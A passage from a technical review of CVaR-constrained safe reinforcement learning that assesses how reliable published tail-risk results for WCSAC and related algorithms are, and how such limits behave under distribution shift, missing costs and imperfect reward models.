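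A test without breaches gives little information about how high the cost of a breach could be. Even if 3,000 test episodes each cost at most 25, an episode could still have a 0.1 per cent chance of costing 1,000. If all other episodes cost 25, the CVaR at ε = 0.1 would be 0.99 × 25 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 34.75. The test would support a VaR limit of 25 at a very strict tail level, but it could not establish a CVaR limit of 25 without more information about the costs.

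All these calculations concern one trained policy. Assessing the algorithm requires several training runs, and most of the experiments here used between three and ten. If an algorithm produces an unsafe policy in one run out of five, there is a 51 per cent chance that three runs will all look safe. From three safe runs out of three, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 63 per cent. With ten out of ten, that upper bound falls to 26 per cent. Running more test episodes on each policy does not reduce this uncertainty.

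The reported CVaR also depends on how a paper combines its runs. If one policy always has a cost of 10 and another always has a cost of 40, pooling their episodes gives a CVaR of 40 at ε = 0.5, but averaging their separate CVaRs gives 25. Yang and colleagues pool episodes, while Tetteh and Fleming average the CVaRs and also check each run separately. Checking each run is the most useful approach for someone who will deploy a single policy.

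The policy tested can also differ from the one trained. Keswani and colleagues train policies that sample actions from a distribution, but test them using only the mean action in each state. Tetteh and Fleming do the same. Removing the noise may make a robot safer near a hazard, so the test results apply to a deployed robot only if it also uses the mean action.

### Mean costs in place of the tail

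Some papers, including one by Keswani and colleagues, train a policy on CVaR but report only its mean cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses mean cost when it compares WCSAC with other algorithms on eight tasks with five seeds. It lists WCSAC's "CVaR confidence level" as 0.9, which would ordinarily mean ε = 0.1, but in WCSAC's notation a risk level of 0.9 means ε = 0.9, which is barely stricter than a limit on the mean.

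Tetteh and Fleming show that a policy with a low mean cost can still have a high tail cost. On PointGoal1, constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but its CVaR at ε = 0.1 was 139. On PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of only 8 but a CVaR of 76, close to the maximum of 80 possible with that mean.

Ranking algorithms by mean cost can also mislead. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) compares several constrained methods, including a version of WCSAC built on TD3 instead of soft actor-critic. RCPO had the lowest mean cost of the constrained methods, at 1.17, but VIA had the lowest collision rate of all the methods, at 1.7 per cent. SAC-Lagrangian had the highest collision rate of the constrained methods, at 36 per cent.

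### Independent tests of WCSAC

Three comparisons from 2025 and 2026 give separate results for WCSAC, and they don't agree on how reliable it is.

Keswani and colleagues report the most favourable results. They tested the quantile version of WCSAC at ε = 0.5 on ten tasks with a limit of 25, and its mean cost was within the limit on nine. On six of those, the mean was at most 12.5, so the CVaR also met the limit. On the other three, the mean was between 15 and 17, which is too high to show whether the CVaR met the limit. On the tenth task, Walker2d, the mean was 29.1, so both the mean and the CVaR exceeded the limit.

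McCarthy and colleagues tested the same version of WCSAC, at the same tail level, on shortened tasks with a limit of 10. It exceeded the limit on PointGoal1, as described above, and by more on PointButton1, where its CVaR over five seeds was 25.8 and its mean cost, 14.8, was also above the limit. Switching to an estimate based on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula brought WCSAC within the limit on PointGoal1 but lowered the CVaR on PointButton1 only to 13.0. McCarthy and colleagues think the original estimate is harder to optimise because it is not linear in the cost distribution. But the replacement also requires a search for η, so the comparison does not show whether the nonlinearity caused the difference.

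Adding more cost critics did not reliably help either. With the new formula, WCSAC's CVaR on PointButton1 was 15.5 with two critics, 10.8 with three, 11.9 with five and 16.0 with eight. The eight-critic result varied so much between seeds that it is only weak evidence that eight critics are worse than three.

Tetteh and Fleming tested the Gaussian version at ε = 0.1 on four speed-limit tasks with a limit of 25. They used three seeds and 100 test episodes per policy.

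| Task | Return | CVaR at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 ± 87 | 0 |
| Ant | −683 ± 230 | 4.5 ± 3.7 |
| Walker2d | 481 ± 64 | 34.3 ± 21.8 |
| Hopper | 1,016 ± 391 | 179.8 ± 165.7 |

WCSAC met the limit with every seed on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its return on Ant was negative. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm had a CVaR of 1.0 and a return of 877 on Hopper (the 2,877 given above is incorrect).

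This is a weak test of WCSAC as a constrained algorithm, because Tetteh and Fleming fixed λ at 5 in every task. The limit of 25 therefore did not affect training, and λ could not rise when costs were too high. They chose a separate λ for each task, between 20 and 30, for their own algorithm, so a λ of 5 may have been too low for Hopper. The results show that the Gaussian critic is unreliable with this fixed penalty, but they do not show how the full algorithm would have performed.

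## Does the bound hold when the environment changes or the cost signal is wrong?

So far, the policies have been tested in the environment they were trained in. Outside the simulator, a robot's floors, sensors and traffic are different, which changes its costs. A CVaR limit gives some protection against these changes, and the amount can be calculated.

Suppose the new environment makes each possible episode ξ times as likely as it was in training. These weights average 1 over the training distribution, and the expected cost in the new environment is E[ξC]. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, build on the dual form of CVaR:

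CVaR_ε(C) = max E[ξC], over all weights with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/ε and E[ξ] = 1.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a short proof. For any η, C is at most η + max(0, C − η), so

E[ξC] ≤ η + E[ξ max(0, C − η)] ≤ η + E[max(0, C − η)]/ε.

The right-hand side reaches its minimum, CVaR, when the worst ε share of episodes has weight 1/ε and the rest have weight zero.

If a policy's CVaR at tail level ε is at most d, its expected cost stays within d in any new environment that makes no episode more than 1/ε times as likely. At ε = 0.1, for example, a type of accident that occurs in 1 per cent of training episodes could occur in up to 10 per cent of episodes in the new environment. A limit on mean cost is the case ε = 1, which allows no change in the probabilities of episodes.

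The bound covers only the mean cost in the new environment. A breach probability of 9 per cent in training could become 90 per cent without violating the bound. To keep the tail within the limit too, the designer has to train at a stricter level. If no episode becomes more than k times as likely, CVaR at level ε in the new environment is at most CVaR at level ε/k in training. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the designer has to train at level 0.01, where CVaR is much harder to estimate. No level protects against an accident that has zero probability in training, because the bound assumes that its probability stays zero in the new environment.

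### Small changes over many steps

The weight of an episode is the product of the probability ratios at its steps. Chow and colleagues describe this as a budget that an adversary must divide over the episode. In an example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, with ε = 0.1, the adversary uses up the whole budget in one step by raising the chance of a bad transition from 0.1 to 1.

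Small changes at each step can also use up the budget of 10. If every step of an episode becomes 1.01 times as likely, the budget runs out after 231 steps, and after 1,000 steps the episode is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. For the budget to last 1,000 steps, the ratio at each step would have to stay below about 1.0023. Most episodes also contain steps that have become less likely, which lowers the product, so a ratio of 1.01 does not always break the bound.

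The bound can fail when the environment changes. For example, a robot slips with probability 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, independently, and each slip costs 1. The mean cost is 10 and the CVaR at ε = 0.1 is just under 16, so the policy meets a limit of 16. On a smoother floor, the slip probability is 0.02 and the mean cost rises to 20, which is already above the limit. An episode with 20 slips is now about 50 times as likely, although the chance of a slip at each step has only doubled.

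A nested CVaR would have covered this change, because its adversary gets a new budget at every step. At ε = 0.5, the adversary doubles the slip probability at each step, and the nested CVaR is exactly 20. The drawback is usually the extra caution described earlier.

### Randomness and ignorance

The cost distribution describes random variation in cost between episodes in the training environment, not the designer's uncertainty about which environment the robot will meet. A million simulated episodes on a dry floor give a precise estimate of the tail there, but they give no information about the tail on a wet floor.

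Designers often deal with uncertainty about the real environment by varying the simulator during training, which treats that uncertainty as randomness between episodes. Suppose an episode has a cost of 5 on a dry floor and 60 on a wet one, and 5 per cent of training episodes have a wet floor. The CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 32.5, but if the real floor is always wet, every episode has a cost of 60. If 10 per cent of training episodes have a wet floor, the CVaR rises to 60. The dual form shows that, in general, a variant must make up at least a fraction ε of training episodes for the CVaR limit to bound the mean cost when that variant is permanent.

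*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) defines a set of possible transition probabilities and minimises the highest CVaR that any of them produces, so the designer does not have to choose these shares. In the example, the highest CVaR is 60 however rare wet floors are, provided that the set includes them, so the designer still has to think of every environment that matters.

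### A CVaR limit on a learned safety function

*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents D-ATACOM, an extension of soft actor-critic designed to account for uncertainty about future safety while the robot is still learning. The designer supplies a function k(s) that is positive when state s is unsafe, and a network learns the distribution of the discounted sum of future violations, max(0, k), from each state. D-ATACOM models this distribution as normal, as the first WCSAC critic did, and requires the CVaR of the sum to stay below a threshold δ.

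Unlike WCSAC, the algorithm changes actions before the robot executes them. It uses a model of the robot's dynamics to convert each proposed action into one that should respect the threshold. It also keeps unsafe transitions in a separate buffer, so that the critic continues to train on them as the policy becomes safer.

Günster and colleagues compared D-ATACOM with WCSAC and other methods on three simulated tasks, using 25 seeds.

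- **Balancing a pole on a moving cart.** D-ATACOM learned fastest among the safe methods and had few violations.
- **Driving past another robot with a moving arm.** It was both the safest and the most successful, and the only method that learned to move out of the way.
- **Air hockey.** It had fewer violations than WCSAC but learned more slowly and earned less. WCSAC hit pucks near the edge of the table by leaving the permitted area.

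The CVaR limit may have contributed little to the impressive driving result, because D-ATACOM had a dynamics model and WCSAC did not. The threshold δ also adapts until the measured average cost matches a budget, so the algorithm in effect limits the mean. When Günster and colleagues varied the tail level in air hockey with δ adapting, final violations were about the same.

The method also probably does not measure the agent's uncertainty from lack of data. Its critic computes variance with the same kind of recursion as WCSAC's, which describes random outcomes, and nothing in that recursion makes the variance large where the agent has little data. In a further test, Günster and colleagues added damping and random disturbances that the dynamics model lacked. Reward fell as the disturbances grew, while safety stayed about the same. But the agent trained in the altered simulator, so the test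 shows that the method can tolerate a wrong dynamics model, but not whether it can tolerate a change after training.

### Tests after a change of environment

Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, did change the environment after training. Their version of soft actor-critic puts risk in the objective and has no cost limit. It maximises

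(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the return plus the entropy bonus. For β close to zero this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises variance. They rejected CVaR because it learns from only a small part of the data.

The agent moves around a 25-cell grid for 200 steps, collecting items and delivering them to a fixed cell. Each move subtracts 1 from its reward and each delivery adds 15. Enders and colleagues trained it on one pattern of where items appear and tested it on that pattern and eleven others. They divided its improvement over a simple greedy rule by the improvement that plain soft actor-critic achieved when trained on the test pattern.

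Plain soft actor-critic kept only 20 per cent of the achievable improvement on the new patterns. The risk-sensitive version kept up to 53 per cent, at β = −2, and also did better than the plain version on the original pattern. But simpler remedies were at least as robust. Keeping the entropy bonus on until the end of training gave 60 per cent, and placing at least 40 per cent of the training items at random gave about 60 to 80 per cent. The stronger entropy bonus and large amounts of random placement both reduced performance on the original pattern.

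These settings were the best of many tried, and a designer who cannot test in the new environment would not know which to choose. The results measure reward, so they do not show whether a cost limit would have held. However, they complicate the advice to keep entropy low in safety-critical tasks, since some entropy may help after the environment changes.

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested a CVaR constraint on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They added a constraint on the CVaR of the return to PPO, so the worst episodes are those with the lowest return. The required CVaR follows a moving average of the policy's own VaR. Since VaR is never below CVaR here, the required CVaR tends to stay above the CVaR the policy achieves, so the constraint works more like a penalty on bad episodes than a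 fixed limit.

They first tried the policies in eight altered simulations. The strictest level, ε = 0.05, did best in four of them, including delayed commands and rough ground, and nearly doubled the average return of ordinary PPO in two. A level of 0.25 did best with changed friction and outdated sensor readings. Ordinary PPO did best on a slope and with changed motor settings. On the real robot, with 15 trials per policy and setting, the success rates were:

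| Setting | PPO | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 30% | 70% | 55% |
| Turf with hidden cones | 55% | 60% | 85% |

The CVaR policies did at least as well as PPO everywhere. A difference of 15 percentage points is only about two trials, however, so the ranking of the two tail levels is uncertain. The strictest policy was sometimes too cautious to climb the ramp.

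Zeng and Dixit also let the robot choose among the three policies by trying them and comparing their returns. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the policy with the most reward within about two minutes. On turf, it ruled out the policy that fell least often (ε = 0.05) because the other two earned more reward. They acknowledge that this selection method ignores the risk of a fall.

The VIA policy from *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* collided more often on a real robot than in simulation. Trained at ε = 0.1, it reached its goal in 98.3 per cent of simulated tests and collided in 1.7 per cent. In 500 trials with a wheeled Jackal robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation, it reached its goal in 90 per cent and collided in 8 per cent. The size of the increase in collisions is uncertain because far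 fewer tests were run in simulation.

A separate check of the trained policy did not detect the increase. For each state on a recorded route, it computes which actions the policy might take if its observations were slightly wrong, then simulates nine of them for one control step. The check passed 99.1 per cent of states in simulation and 99.2 per cent in reality. It covers small observation errors but not other problems such as motor delays, which the paper names as one cause of the lower success rate.

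*Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) uses ordinary cost constraints instead of tail limits, citing the difficulty of implementing distributional critics and tuning risk settings.

### Duality when the model is uncertain

A designer who is uncertain about the environment could require the limit to hold in the worst of several possible environments. Strong duality holds for limits on average cost in a known environment, but Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that it can fail under this worst-case requirement. Their result is for limits on average cost, not CVaR.

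Their example amounts to a machine that earns 1 for each step it runs and one safety credit for each step in maintenance. While it runs, the agent can request maintenance. The request succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the machine runs again one step later. The discount factor is 0.5. We require at least 0.1 discounted credits in the worst case. (The published example requires 1, but no policy can guarantee more than about 0.22.)

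The worst case for the reward is a success probability of 0.75, because the machine then stops more often, while the worst case for the credits is 0.25. A policy that requests maintenance with a fixed probability at every running step needs that probability to be about 0.42 to meet the requirement, and it then guarantees a reward of 1.727. The dual problem gives 1.755, leaving a small gap of 0.028.

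A policy with memory can close the gap, as in the earlier peak-cost example. Suppose the agent chooses at random at the start either to always request maintenance, with probability 0.45, or to never request it. This policy guarantees 0.1 credits and a reward of 1.755. In a known environment, remembering the initial choice would bring no advantage, because some memoryless policy would visit each state just as often as this one does. Here, no single memoryless policy can match it for every possible success probability.

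A CVaR limit has a similar structure because its dual form evaluates cost under the worst reweighting but leaves the reward as it was in training. But the reweighting can also make one side of the coin used to randomise more likely, which is why randomising did not close the gap in the robot's decision between waiting, a detour and a shortcut.

The proposed algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), does not use a multiplier. At each update, it estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of each constraint. If a constraint's value falls short by more than a tolerance, the update improves that value. Otherwise, it improves the reward. The algorithm keeps the best policy found within the tolerance. The proof guarantees that this policy is nearly optimal, with an error that grows with the differences between the possible environments and does not shrink with more training.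 The tolerance for violations grows in the same way, so the guarantee weakens as the designer becomes less certain about the environment.

In a grid task, RRPO learned a longer route that stayed safe when the ground became slippery, while a version without worst-case estimates learned the short, risky one. In a task where a car climbs a hill under a speed limit, RRPO had much lower costs after gravity increased by 20 per cent. None of the published work covered here combines this approach with a CVaR limit in soft actor-critic.

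### Missing and wrong costs

No choice of ε limits a harm that the cost function does not count. If the cost function counts only steps in hazards, and a robot breaks a vase but never enters a hazard, C is always zero, and so is every reweighted average of C.

A limit on recorded cost can make unrecorded harm more likely. Suppose one route earns 10 and causes a recorded harm of 20, another earns 9 and causes an unrecorded harm of 50, and a harmless route earns 4. Without a limit, the agent takes the first route. With a limit of 10, it takes the second, and the harm rises from 20 to 50. Lowering ε doesn't help, because the recorded cost of the second route is zero.

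If the cost signal misses some costs, it can understate the CVaR by more than it understates the mean. The true cost is the recorded cost plus the missed cost, and the CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs. If a sensor misses a cost of 50 in 2 per cent of episodes, the true mean is 1 higher than the recorded mean. At ε = 0.1, the true CVaR can be up to 10 higher, so a policy with a recorded CVaR of 25 could have a true CVaR of 35.

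A cost can also be present but badly scaled. In VIA's navigation task, each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle costs 1, and a collision, at 0.4 metres, ends the episode. A robot that crashes quickly can therefore accumulate less cost than one that passes slowly and safely at 0.45 metres. With a cost limit of 10, a policy could crash in every episode and still satisfy the limit if each episode had fewer than ten steps that incurred a cost. This may partly explain why RCPO had more collisions than VIA despite its lower mean cost.

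A substitute for the true cost can work if it is closely tied to the harm. Lee and colleagues withheld the benchmark's cost from the agent during training in their speed-limit tasks and constrained the agent's velocity instead. This case is favourable because the benchmark's cost depends directly on velocity.

Language models are a harder case. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) puts CVaR in the training objective, without a separate limit, and uses a single reward model to judge safety. If that model gives a harmful answer a high score, the answer falls outside the bad tail. Even a correctly scored harmful answer affects training only if it is sampled. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that training usually samples from the language model itself, which may rarely produce low-scoring answers.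 Its method samples such answers more often, so the model gets more updates on rare failures, but those failures are still identified by their score.
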